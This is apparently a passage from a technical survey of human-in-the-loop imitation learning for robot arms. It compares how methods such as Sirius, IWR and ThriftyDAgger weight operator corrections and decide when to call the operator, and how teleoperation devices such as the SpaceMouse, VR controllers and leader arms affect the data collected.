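This makes handing back control very quick, but a SpaceMouse operator who stops to think may do it by accident, whereas a phone operator can pause while still holding the button. In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same device but reduce this risk with a delay. Any movement of the knob takes control, but the policy resumes only after a short period without input.

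### Four classes of data

IWR treats all of the robot's actions alike, including those that made the operator step in. In the coffee-pod episode described earlier, the policy was moving the pod left when the operator took over. IWR would train the next policy to copy that movement along with the robot's other actions.

Sirius sorts the data into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, pre-intervention data and all other robot actions. Liu and colleagues read a takeover as a judgement on the robot. As long as the operator lets the robot continue, its actions are probably reasonable. When the operator steps in, the last few actions were probably bad. Each class $c$ gets the weight

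$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of the class in the recorded data and $P^*(c)$ the share it should have in training. Corrections get half of the total and pre-intervention data get nothing. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the other robot actions take up the rest. Training then maximises the average of $w(c)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, so an action with a weight of 5 affects the policy five times as much as one with a weight of 1.

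An invented dataset of 10,000 samples shows how this differs from IWR:

| Class | Samples | Share in training | Weight in Sirius | Weight in IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Corrections | 1,000 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Pre-intervention data | 500 | 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Other robot actions | 6,500 | 30% | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The weights in the last column are on the same scale, so a correction again counts nine times as much as any other sample. Both methods treat corrections identically, but IWR groups demonstrations with the robot's own actions, which nearly halves the demonstrations' influence. Sirius avoids this reduction because demonstrations are still valuable in the early rounds, when the robot's own data are poor.

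The length of the pre-intervention window depends on how quickly the operator reacts. Liu and colleagues observed an average delay of 2 seconds, or about 15 robot actions at roughly 7.5 actions per second, and therefore put the last 15 actions before each takeover in the pre-intervention class. On a robot controlled at 20 Hz, the same delay would cover 40 actions, and a 15-action window would reach back only 0.75 seconds. Spencer and colleagues also used 15 steps for their small car, but the number has no special significance. The window for another robot should be based on the operator's delay in seconds and the robot's control rate.

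### Sirius in simulation and on real robots

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks, using a Franka arm and policies that worked from camera images. In the two simulated tasks, the arm either fitted a square nut over a column or inserted a hook into a very small hole and hung a wrench on it. In the two real-robot tasks, it either pushed two gears onto their shafts or opened a drawer, put a coffee pod in a holder and closed the drawer. Each starting policy was trained on 30 to 80 demonstrations, and three rounds followed under the same rules as in the IWR study.

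Sirius ended with the highest success rate on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it improved on the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. The 27% figure has weaker support because each method had only one training run per real task. The team chose the best of five saved versions in a quick trial and then tested it 32 times, so a single success or failure changes the success rate by about 3 percentage points. The simulated figures come from three training runs, with 100 trials for each saved version.

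Plain cloning and Implicit Q-Learning, trained on the data that Sirius had collected, both did worse than Sirius. Cloning did badly because it copied the robot's mistakes. Implicit Q-Learning trains a critic on recorded data, here with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for each step of a takeover and −0.25 for each pre-intervention step. The operator rescued every run, so the data contained only successes. This probably hurt Implicit Q-Learning, because its critic had little to compare them with.

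Liu and colleagues then removed the special weighting of demonstrations, corrections and pre-intervention data one at a time, and success fell in each case. They used data from the first round of the simulated tasks, which came from the plain starting policy and so did not favour their method. They also varied the share of training given to corrections, and success peaked at 50%. At the highest share, training used only demonstrations and corrections, the data HG-DAgger would keep, and success was lower than at 50%, in line with the IWR results.

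*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the 50% share to a much more complicated robot, training a VLA to control an arm and a many-jointed hand. After three rounds, the robot pulled a tissue from a packet in 19 of 20 attempts and picked up a plush toy in 13 of 20. A version without the weighting succeeded in 16 and 4 attempts, respectively. The difference on the tissue task could be luck, but the difference on the toy task is harder to attribute to luck.

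IWR and Sirius both seem to depend on having good demonstrations in their training data. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) started from weak policies and gave the methods only recordings of runs with takeovers. IWR and Sirius struggled in most of the simulated tasks and on a real arm fitting a block through a hole. The operator was in control less than 30% of the time in the simulated runs, so most of the actions available to copy came from the weak policy. Reweighting could reduce this problem but not remove it. In a drawer-opening task, both methods improved as the team added expert demonstrations, and became competitive with MILE.

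### Choosing which runs to keep

A robot that learns during deployment keeps accumulating data. By the third round, Liu and colleagues had more than 3,000 recorded runs of the nut task and more than 1,600 of the wrench task. They tried keeping only 500 and compared five ways of choosing which runs to delete: those with the fewest takeovers, those with the most, the oldest, the newest, or a random selection.

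Of these strategies, only deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers did as well as keeping everything, and sometimes it did better. It also halved the training time needed to reach 90% success. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because it preserves the most corrections and because runs that went wrong tend to contain a wider variety of situations.

This can be consistent with IWR's reason for keeping the robot's actions, because runs with takeovers also contain long stretches in which the robot acts alone. Apparently those stretches are enough to keep the policy steady, and hundreds more recordings of the robot succeeding by itself add little.

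### Less steering, more watching

The operator's share of control fell from round to round on all four tasks, and fell faster with Sirius than with IWR. On the nut task, takeovers also became rarer and shorter. Liu and colleagues illustrate the change with ten consecutive runs of the gear task. The operator had to help often at the start but very little by the third round.

However, as with HG-DAgger, collecting a fixed number of corrections takes longer as the policy improves. If the demonstrations contain 9,000 samples, each round needs 3,000 corrections. At an intervention rate of 30%, the operator has to watch 10,000 steps to collect them, or about 22 minutes at 7.5 actions per second. At a rate of 5%, the operator has to watch 60,000 steps, which takes more than two hours. The time spent steering is the same in both rounds, so all the additional time is spent watching. The nut task began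 with 50 demonstrations and reached 3,000 runs, which suggests that this effect was substantial.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention rate is a simple measure and that Sirius still needs constant attention. Each task had only one operator, so the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. Sirius-Fleet, a successor described in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), adds software that predicts trouble and alerts the operator. Its experiments involved five operators, and its developers say it best suits slow tasks, where a person can easily correct the robot after an alert.

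### When the actions before a takeover were fine

As with EIL, the mistake that matters may have happened before the window begins. Suppose the robot picks up the coffee pod at a slight angle and carries it smoothly to the machine, and the operator takes over when it doesn't fit the slot. Sirius discards the last 15 actions before the takeover, though they may have been the best possible for a crooked pod. The bad grasp happened ten seconds earlier, so it counts as normal robot behaviour and the next policy learns to repeat it.

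*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) finds that operators also tend to wait until progress stalls before stepping in, rather than react to a single bad action. At Sirius's speed, a robot that hovers over the slot for six seconds produces about 45 useless actions, and a 15-step window removes only a third of them.

Cautious operators cause the opposite error. An operator may take over while the robot is still doing well because they don't trust it near a glass, or because they need to move the arm out of a colleague's way. The takeover is then weak evidence about the quality of the preceding actions. A fixed window also doesn't account for variation in reaction time. If the average delay is 2 seconds, some takeovers will come after half a second, when only about four of the 15 discarded actions followed the mistake.

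How much these errors matter depends on how training uses the label. Sirius ignores pre-intervention data, so it only discards any good actions in the window, and the robot has plenty of others. EIL teaches the policy to avoid pre-intervention actions, so a wrong label does more harm. When Zhu and colleagues used EIL with late takeovers, they tried marking all 30 steps before each takeover as bad. This worked poorly, apparently because the 30 steps included both good and bad actions. They eventually marked only the steps outside the 30-step window as good.

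Even so, ignoring the last two seconds before a takeover has a drawback, because the robot is often approaching a bottleneck then. IWR keeps the robot's actions so that the next policy will reach the places where corrections begin. In the two simulated tasks where Liu and colleagues tested this, removing the bad actions helped more than keeping the approach. The result could be different for an operator who takes over early. When a run contains several takeovers, Han and colleagues discard even more, keeping only the part from the last takeover onwards because they expect the earlier parts to be inconsistent.

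Some newer methods replace fixed weights with estimates of how useful each action was. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) keeps fixed weights of 1 for demonstrations and corrections and 0 for failed robot runs, but it learns the weights for successful robot runs and can also learn them for corrections.

The graph method of Li and colleagues weights actions by their progress toward success instead of by class. It links recorded moments that look alike in all three camera views and have the gripper in the same state, then finds the shortest route from each moment to a successful ending. A short sequence of actions gets a high weight if it shortens the remaining route and a weight of 0 if it makes no progress, whoever was in control.

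On one of their assembly tasks, pre-intervention data received 42% of the weight of normal data on average. So the actions before a takeover were worse than usual, as Sirius assumes, but many of them still moved the task forward. The method also had the highest final success rate on four real tasks, ahead of plain training on all the data and two other weighting schemes. Li and colleagues did not include Sirius's fixed weights in that comparison, so it is not known how much lower the success rate would be with that simpler rule.

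## Comparisons of SpaceMouse, virtual reality, hand guiding and leader arms

IWR and Sirius can only reweight the corrections that an operator records, and the quality of those corrections depends partly on the control device. The IWR study used only a phone and the Sirius study only a SpaceMouse, so we can't tell from either study how much the choice of device matters. Other researchers have compared devices directly, usually by asking people to carry out whole tasks by remote control (*teleoperation*).

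### Fast movements favour virtual reality

In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka had 25 people control a seven-jointed Franka arm, first with a virtual-reality (VR) controller and then with a SpaceMouse. The VR headset served only to track the controller, and participants saw no virtual scene. They practised by stacking cubes for up to three minutes, then had up to five attempts at each of four tasks. In the two static tasks, the robot could move in separate steps. In the two dynamic tasks, it had to flip an object in a pan or pull a sheet of paper from under a bottle in one continuous motion. The success rates, in per cent of attempts, were:

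| Task | VR controller | SpaceMouse |
|---|---|---|
| First static task | 94.0 | 84.0 |
| Second static task | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 31.2 | 0 |
| Pulling paper from under a bottle | 50.9 | 33.3 |

The paper gives no standardised effect sizes. The differences were statistically significant on the dynamic tasks but not on the static ones, although people were significantly faster with VR on all four tasks.

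The VR interface copies the hand's displacement, so the gripper flicks when the operator flicks their wrist. The SpaceMouse sets a speed and smooths the same motion into a steady turn, and nobody managed to flip the object with it. However, people using VR often pulled the paper so fast that they triggered the robot's speed limit.

On the System Usability Scale, a ten-question rating from 0 to 100, VR averaged 79.1 and the SpaceMouse 40.5. Average workload on a seven-point scale was 2.87 for VR and 3.91 for the SpaceMouse. All participants used VR first for safety reasons, so practice should have improved their SpaceMouse results, while tiredness may have worsened them. Zhou, Hou and Baraka conclude from task success and speed that VR yields better demonstrations, but they did not log the robot's movements or train a policy on them.

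### Rotations can favour either device

Aoki and Itadera (2026), in *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, found one task that suited a SpaceMouse-type device better. Their 23 participants used a small Kinova arm to push buttons, or to turn knobs by 180°, as many times as possible in three minutes. They had already practised both tasks with both devices, and the order of the devices varied. Both devices sent speed commands to the robot, and the researchers matched their sensitivity so neither gained an advantage by moving the arm faster.

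People pushed more buttons with VR than with the 3D mouse (Cohen's *d* = 0.96, or almost one standard deviation). They turned more knobs with the 3D mouse (*d* = 0.69) and rated it as less work for that task (*d* = 0.67). The knob results cover only 20 people, partly because two others had rubbed the knobs without really turning them. Overall workload for the buttons hardly differed (*d* = 0.17), but only because VR was more tiring and the 3D mouse more frustrating, and these differences cancelled out.

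The knob result makes sense physically because a wrist can't comfortably turn through 180°. VR users had to make large movements or several smaller ones, and they tended to drift off the knob's axis. 3D mouse users could hold a slight twist until the knob had turned far enough.

Smith and Kennedy, in *Towards Accessible Robot Control*, found the opposite for a different kind of rotation. They compared the SpaceMouse with a mixed-reality headset that overlays a virtual gripper on the real scene. The user pinches and drags the virtual gripper, and the robot follows. Fifteen people did four short tasks with a Kinova Gen3 arm, and ten others did two longer ones with an xArm 7, after up to five minutes' practice per device. Completion times differed significantly between the two devices on only two of the six tasks. People were faster with the SpaceMouse at putting a tic-tac-toe piece into a slot,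 and faster with mixed reality at putting a roll of paper towels on its holder, which requires a large rotation.

A knob turns around one axis and stays in place, whereas the operator has to tilt the paper roll and then keep steering it. On the Kinova, the SpaceMouse moved the gripper along the axes of the robot's base but rotated it around the gripper's own axes. After the gripper tilts by 90°, a twist of the SpaceMouse that previously turned it around a vertical axis turns it around a horizontal one. Participants had to relearn the controls after such rotations, often by trial and error.

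Researchers who use a SpaceMouse for takeovers sometimes avoid the problem by simplifying the controls. The laboratory robot described earlier had two of its rotations on separate keys. In one experiment, Teegavarapu and colleagues removed rotation altogether, leaving three directions of movement and the gripper, so that people could more easily intervene in time.

### Guiding the arm by hand

In *kinesthetic teaching*, or hand guiding, a person moves the robot through the task by hand while its motors cancel out its weight. Smith and Kennedy used this as a benchmark for the best that people could do. With the two remote-control devices, participants took about 1.5 to 2 times as long and succeeded up to four times less often. The effect size for completion time (generalised eta squared, roughly the share of variation explained by the method) ranged from 0.20 for the tic-tac-toe piece to 0.60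 for putting a mug in a cabinet. The exception was the tic-tac-toe task, where people were not significantly slower with the SpaceMouse than with hand guiding.

Participants said that guiding the arm by hand let them control each joint and feel which way the arm could move. With the other two methods, they often got stuck near the joint limits. But hand guiding was by far the most physically demanding method and the SpaceMouse the least, and the effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.61). Mental demand did not differ significantly between methods. Everyone started with hand guiding, so they had more practice at the tasks by the time they used the other two methods.

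Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach a Franka arm three tasks by hand guiding, with a gamepad and with hand gestures. They then replayed each recording, usually at least three times, to see whether the robot could repeat the task:

| Method | Picking a peg | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guiding | 88.0% (17 s) | 83.0% (20 s) | 58.1% (24 s) |
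| Gamepad | 99.2% (26 s) | 80.3% (39 s) | 53.1% (65 s) |
| Hand gestures | 92.7% (38 s) | 72.2% (42 s) | 48.8% (75 s) |

The times in brackets are average demonstration lengths. Hand guiding was much faster, but its replay success was only 3 to 5 points higher than the gamepad's on the two harder tasks, and the gamepad did better on the easy one. With eight participants, differences this small are weak evidence. Also, a successful replay shows only that a recording works in the same scene, not that a policy can learn from it.

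### Training a policy on each device's demonstrations

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, trained policies on demonstrations recorded with hand guiding, VR and a SpaceMouse. One person practised equally with all three methods, then used each to record 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks. The policies trained on hand-guided data did best at opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down, but did worse than those trained on VR or SpaceMouse data at pressing a hand-sanitiser pump.

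The pump exposes a weakness in how hand guiding produces training data. While a person moves the arm, the computer records where it goes, but the robot issues no commands that a policy could copy. The team therefore reset the scene and had the robot retrace the path. Each action was the difference between the recorded position and the robot's current one,

$$a_t = p_t^{\text{demo}} - p_t .$$

This works in free space, but in contact the robot's controller behaves like a spring, so it presses only if its target lies beyond the point where the gripper has stopped. If the pump needs 20 N, for example, and the spring's stiffness is 1,000 N/m, the target must be 2 cm below the depth the gripper has to reach. The recording contains only that depth, so the robot presses too weakly. To correct this, the team added the error from the first replay to the commands and replayed them. The robot then pressed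 the pump, but its actions were jerky and hard to learn from.

They also measured how consistent the demonstrations were. For each recorded pair $(s,a)$ in the dataset $D$, they found the $K$ moments $N_K(s)$ at which the robot's pose was most similar, and compared the action with the average of the actions taken there:

$$\text{action variance}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\Bigl\lVert a-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(s',a')\in N_K(s)}a'\Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

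Hand-guided data had lower action variance on the drawer and glass tasks, while data from the remote-control devices covered a wider range of situations. Variance matters because a policy that minimises squared error averages conflicting actions. If a demonstrator moves 2 mm left from a pose in one recording and 2 mm right from the same pose in the next, the policy learns to stand still. Combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from VR gave success rates 20% higher on average than using one method alone. On the glass task, however, the success rate was 75% with the mixture and 70% with hand guiding alone, a difference of one success in 20 trials.

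In a separate study, 12 students needed less practice with hand guiding than with remote control and found it less mentally demanding. Most would still choose remote control to collect a large dataset, because guiding the arm is tiring.

Hand guiding is harder to use for takeovers because the extra replay requires restoring the scene. Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, point out that a policy's failures can't be reliably reproduced, so a correction must succeed the first time. The operator's hands may also block the cameras. CR-DAgger, an earlier system, does let people correct a running robot by hand, using a handle that measures force.

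### Leader arms, and why a takeover is a different test

A leader arm gives the operator some of the feel of hand guiding without the robot's weight. In *GELLO*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2023) built one half the size of the robot arm for less than $300. Its joints correspond to the robot's, so the operator can feel when the robot is close to a joint limit. Twelve people with no professional training in teleoperation controlled two UR5 arms with three interfaces: a pair of GELLOs, two VR controllers and two SpaceMouse devices. After five minutes' practice with each, they hung up a hat, opened a case to take out a sleeping mask, handed over a banana, folded a towel and plugged in a USB cable.

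The average success rates were 92% with GELLO, 72% with VR and 63% with the SpaceMouse. One GELLO trial ended with the robot arms hitting themselves or each other, compared with five VR trials. Wu and colleagues noticed that people using the other devices watched the grippers and forgot about the rest of the arms. Because the participants were beginners, the gap could be smaller for trained operators.

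In all of these studies, the person is in control from the start, knows the task and begins from a prepared position. In a takeover, the robot is already moving, in whatever pose the policy has put it in, and the operator may have only a second or two to react. None of the studies measured how long people took to gain control of a moving robot, or what the robot did in the first moments afterwards.

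The ranking could change under those conditions. GELLO has rubber bands or springs to hold it up, but its motors don't follow the robot, so the robot could lurch at takeover if the two are in different poses. A SpaceMouse has no pose to match, and its slowness matters less if the correction is only a few centimetres. The tic-tac-toe result suggests that it can be good enough for the small adjustments that a bottleneck requires.

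### Leader arms that follow the robot

The mismatch disappears if motors keep the leader arm aligned with the robot while the policy is in control. In *HACTS*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare this to a car's steering wheel, which should turn along with an automated driving system so that the driver can grab it safely. Their device copies the robot's joint angles until the operator presses a foot pedal, and then the robot copies the device. The parts cost $247, and the robot only has to report its joint positions, which nearly all robot arms can do.

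Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, added force feedback. If $\theta_L$ and $\theta_F$ are the joint angles of the leader and the robot, their motors apply the torques

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tau_L &= \alpha K_p(\theta_F-\theta_L)+\beta K_d(\dot\theta_F-\dot\theta_L),\\
\tau_F &= K_p(\theta_L-\theta_F)+K_d(\dot\theta_L-\dot\theta_F).
\end{aligned}
$$

Each arm pulls the other towards its own position and speed. When a table stops the robot, the two arms' joint angles diverge and the operator feels resistance, which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale down to a comfortable level. The leader's motors are stiff while the policy is in control, so that the leader follows the robot closely, and softer once the operator takes over.

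The leader arms in *I3L* follow the policy's targets instead of the robot's measured position. Sensors in the grips detect a touch, so the operator doesn't need a pedal or button. The system uses different thresholds for detecting a touch and a release, and waits briefly after a release, so that a slipping finger doesn't return control to the policy. On a two-armed mobile robot, touching either grip takes over the arms, torso, wheels and grippers together. Otherwise the policy might drive the robot away while the operator was correcting an arm. The parts for this version cost about $1,260.

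All three teams found that robots learned more from takeovers than from the same number of extra demonstrations. Xu and colleagues trained one policy on 100 demonstrations and another on 50 demonstrations and 50 recordings with takeovers. The second policy succeeded more often on all three tasks (80%, 90% and 70%, compared with 60%, 80% and 60%), but with ten trials per task, each gap was only one or two successes. When they moved the objects to new positions, the first policy never succeeded and the second succeeded in 30% to 50% of trials. Only the takeover data included the new positions, however, so this comparison favored the second policy.

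RoboCopilot's kitchen task had four stages, from opening a cabinet to turning a dial on a stove. After 45 recordings, the policy trained with takeovers completed all four stages in 30% of trials, while the policy trained only on demonstrations never did. The operator controlled the robot for 52% of the steps in the takeover version.

*I3L* has the strongest results. On six real-robot tasks, with 25 trials each, average success rose from 19% to 95% after 100 recordings with corrections, compared with 63% after 100 extra demonstrations. Across these tasks and two in simulation, the time under operator control per run fell by 72% over four rounds. Three people with different levels of experience tried the system on a mug-hanging task. The cumulative share of control fell from 34.6% to 19.9% for one of them, but only from 16.4% to 14.7% for another.

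On the same study's two simulated tasks, however, Sirius's weights ended at 78.8% and 71.6%, below the 92.8% and 90.0% reached with HG-DAgger's rule of keeping only demonstrations and corrections. A person chose when to intervene, but a script produced the corrective movements. These were probably cleaner than a human's, and it is unclear whether this favoured one rule over the other.

None of the three teams compared its leader arm with another takeover device. Their results support takeovers as a source of data, but don't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping the two arms aligned. Motors also can't align a person's own fingers or body with a robot, so the gloves in HandITL and the whole-body motion capture in ROVE, both described later, need other solutions.

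### Adjustable scale, and a comparison of takeover devices

Yan and colleagues built a leader arm that follows the robot but doesn't need the same joints. A computer matches the positions of the two grippers and works out the joint angles for each arm. This also allows the movements to differ in size. If $x_l$ and $x_f$ are the positions of the leader's and the robot's grippers, and $c_l$ and $c_t$ the centres of their workspaces, then

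$$x_f=\alpha\,(x_l-c_l)+c_t .$$

With $\alpha=2$, a 10 mm hand movement moves the robot 20 mm, which suits carrying an object across a table. With $\alpha=0.5$, the same movement moves the robot 5 mm, and a 1 mm hand tremor moves it 0.5 mm. Rotations are not scaled.

The operator chooses the scale in advance and can't vary it continuously during a run. If the leader were 10 cm from its centre and $\alpha$ changed from 2 to 0.5, the robot's target would jump from 20 cm to 5 cm from the centre of its workspace.

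The test task was a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the robot has to fit a disk with a 15.6 mm hole over a 13.6 mm pole. At the default scale, the human operator succeeded only about 40% of the time. In recordings of the final alignment, the root-mean-square deviation from the target was 6.5 mm sideways and 4.3 mm forwards at a scale of $\alpha=2$, and 2.4 mm in both directions at $\alpha=0.5$. At the larger scale, the operator reached the target sooner but overshot and swung back and forth, which is also a poor example for a policy to copy.

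Yan and colleagues also made the comparison that the user studies lack. They ran the same base policy, collected corrections with a keyboard, a VR controller or their leader arm, and trained a separate policy on each set. The second task was to sort three coloured cubes into matching containers. Each policy had 50 trials per task:

| Data added to 25 demonstrations | Cube sorting | Tower of Hanoi | Collection time (cubes, tower) |
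|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 54% | – |
| 25 more demonstrations | 40% | 60% | 1,233 s, 474 s |
| 25 corrections by keyboard | 48% | 66% | 335 s, 261 s |
| 25 corrections by VR | 62% | 74% | 267 s, 333 s |
| 25 corrections by leader arm | 64% | 86% | 253 s, 227 s |

Corrections from any of the devices were more useful than extra demonstrations and took less time to record. The cube-sorting corrections with the leader arm took about 10 seconds each, so the recording times probably leave out the time the operator spent just watching.

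VR and the leader arm differed by only one success on cube sorting. On the Tower of Hanoi, the gap was six successes out of 50, which could still be chance. Both policies grasped the disk 90% of the time, but the one trained with the leader arm was better at fitting it over the pole (92% compared with 78%). Finer control should help with that step, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the scaling from that of the leader arm itself.

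The keyboard stood in for the SpaceMouse because both set the robot's speed. But a key is only on or off, while a gentle push on a SpaceMouse moves the robot slowly, so the keyboard results probably understate how well a SpaceMouse would do.

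## ThriftyDAgger: supervising several robots at once

A better control device makes corrections easier to perform, but the operator still has to watch the robot between them. Suppose an operator supervises one robot for an eight-hour shift, and the robot needs 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes. The operator takes over 24 times and steers for a total of 12 minutes, an intervention rate of 2.5%. The operator spends the other 7 hours and 48 minutes watching, because nobody knows when the next failure will come. If the robot failed half as often, the intervention rate would halve, but the operator would still have to watch for the whole shift.

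In robot-gated control, software calls the operator, who can do other work or supervise more robots between calls. ThriftyDAgger is a robot-gated method from 2021, and its developers tested it with people who supervised three robots at once.

### The cost of an interruption

Each call has a cost of its own. The operator has to drop what they were doing, get to the controls and work out what is going wrong. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the operator's burden as

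$$B = L\cdot C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches between robot and human control (in either direction), $L$ the time that each switch takes and $D$ the time spent steering. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost $20L+20$, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost $4L+20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, that is 120 compared with 40, for the same amount of steering. The formula has no term for watching, so it suits robot-gated control but understates the burden of a method like HG-DAgger.

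SafeDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method, often switches control between the robot and the operator. It trains a classifier to predict whether the policy's next action would differ from the operator's by more than a set threshold. If so, the operator takes over, and the same classifier determines when control returns to the robot. When the predicted difference hovers around the threshold, control can switch every few steps.

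LazyDAgger makes two changes to prevent this. While the operator is steering, the software compares the operator's actual movements with what the policy would have done, instead of predicting the difference. It also returns control to the policy only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. Similarly, a thermostat might switch the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C to avoid frequent switching. LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger, both in three simulated tasks with a program as the expert and on a real robot handling fabric.

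LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the operator's actions so that the recordings cover more situations. This isn't a problem when the operator is a program, but to a person it might feel like the unresponsive steering that HG-DAgger was designed to avoid.

### Novelty and risk

A difference between the policy's action and the operator's is not always a good reason to interrupt the operator. An arm crossing empty space can take many equally good paths, whereas a slight difference can ruin a grasp. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two other estimates to decide when to request help.

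*Novelty* measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Like doubt in HG-DAgger, it is calculated from the disagreement within an ensemble. ThriftyDAgger's ensemble has five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the operator's data. ThriftyDAgger uses novelty during training to determine whether the robot or the operator is in control, which HG-DAgger does not do with doubt.

*Risk* covers situations that are familiar but difficult, such as a ring wedged against the side of the peg it should slide over. A critic estimates

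$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}}(s_{t+k})\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Bigr],$$

which Hoque and colleagues treat as the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task by itself. The risk is $1-Q$. The critic learns from the robot's own runs as well as the operator's actions, and it needs to be only accurate enough to tell risky situations from safe ones. In a novel situation its estimate means little, but there the novelty test already triggers a call.

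In simulation, the full method produced a policy that put the ring on the peg without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced this to 49.

### Four thresholds from one budget

The operator sets a single number $\alpha$, the share of time steps at which the system may call for help. The system calls the operator when the novelty or risk of the current situation exceeds its threshold. After every episode, the software updates both thresholds so that a share $\alpha$ of all the situations the policy has visited so far lies above each one. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 10,000 past situations, 100 lie above each threshold.

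Control returns to the policy when the risk is below the median for past situations and the policy's proposed action differs from the operator's by less than the average difference in the operator's recordings.

The tests differ because the operator's actions are available only during a takeover. Until then, the software has to rely on the disagreement among the five networks. Once the operator takes over, it can use their actions, which are more direct evidence of whether the policy would cope. The lower risk limit prevents rapid switching. For example, the system might call the operator at a risk of 0.8, with the ring jammed against the peg, and the operator's first movement might free the ring and lower the risk to 0.6. With a single threshold, control would return at once, and the policy might jam the ring again. If the lower limit is a median risk of 0.3, the operator keeps control until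 the ring is in a much safer position.

The budget has two weaknesses. It reflects how much help the operator can give, which may be more or less than the robot needs. It also limits how often the system calls, without limiting how long the operator then has to steer. The second weakness shows in the simulated ring task, in which each method ran for 10,000 steps with a human at a keyboard:

| Method | Takeovers | Steps under operator control | Success without help after training |
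|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

With a budget of 1%, ThriftyDAgger's operator was steering for 42% of the steps. The policy therefore had more than twice as many corrections to learn from as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its lead. In a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger again collected more corrections (4,196 compared with 2,858), but its policy succeeded less often (52% of attempts compared with 56%). When a real surgical robot threaded a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, with similar amounts of steering. So there is little evidence that the software picks better moments for a takeover than a person does.

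ThriftyDAgger had 80 fewer switches than HG-DAgger on the ring task and 2,448 more steps of steering. Under the burden formula, its total burden is lower only if each switch counts for more than about 31 steps. But HG-DAgger's operator also had to watch the other 8,295 steps, and ThriftyDAgger is meant to remove that work.

### Ten people and three robots

The user study had ten participants, seven men and three women aged 18 to 37, some of whom knew nothing about robotics. Each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task and tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps per method. With the robot-gated methods, participants played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards, until a chime signalled that a robot needed help. They then switched screens, helped every robot in the queue and returned to the game. With HG-DAgger, participants had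 no game to play; they watched videos of all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in.

| Average per person | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Tasks completed by the robots | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Time spent steering (s) | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Total time (s) | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

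With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next-best methods, and participants found 58% more pairs. A robot waited in the queue for 26 steps on average, compared with 37 for LazyDAgger and 38 for SafeDAgger.

With both HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, users had about 260 seconds left after subtracting steering time from total time. ThriftyDAgger's users spent that time on the card game because the software monitored the robots for them, while HG-DAgger's users had to watch the robots themselves. The HG-DAgger sessions ran longer partly because the computer needed more time to draw three robots at once.

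Afterwards, participants rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5 on two NASA-TLX scales. Both ratings were higher for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than for LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, which scored about the same. Hoque and colleagues plot these ratings without giving exact values.

The two unpopular methods seem to have been tiring for different reasons. HG-DAgger's users found it hard to keep track of three robots at once. A person steering one robot can easily miss a failure in the other two, which may also be why the robots completed so few tasks. SafeDAgger's users complained that they couldn't make progress in the game and that the robots kept needing help in nearly the same situation. These users had only about 7 seconds of free time per takeover, compared with 19 for LazyDAgger and 33 for ThriftyDAgger.

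The interruptions did not clearly slow the game, though. People found about 6.4 pairs per minute of free time with both SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, although SafeDAgger interrupted them twice as often. They found 7.6 pairs per free minute with ThriftyDAgger, so most of the advantage in pairs found came from having more free time.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the counts. Participants gave them from memory after finishing all four conditions, and the HG-DAgger condition was a different job because it had no card game. The robots could stand still while they waited for help, which a car on a motorway can't do.

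### How attention declines

Ten minutes of supervision is too short to show how attention changes over a shift. Psychologists have studied the decline in attention over time, called the *vigilance decrement*, since the 1940s, when Mackworth began his research on radar operators. A review, *Underload on the Road*, reports that most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes and that it is more likely when the events to detect are rare.

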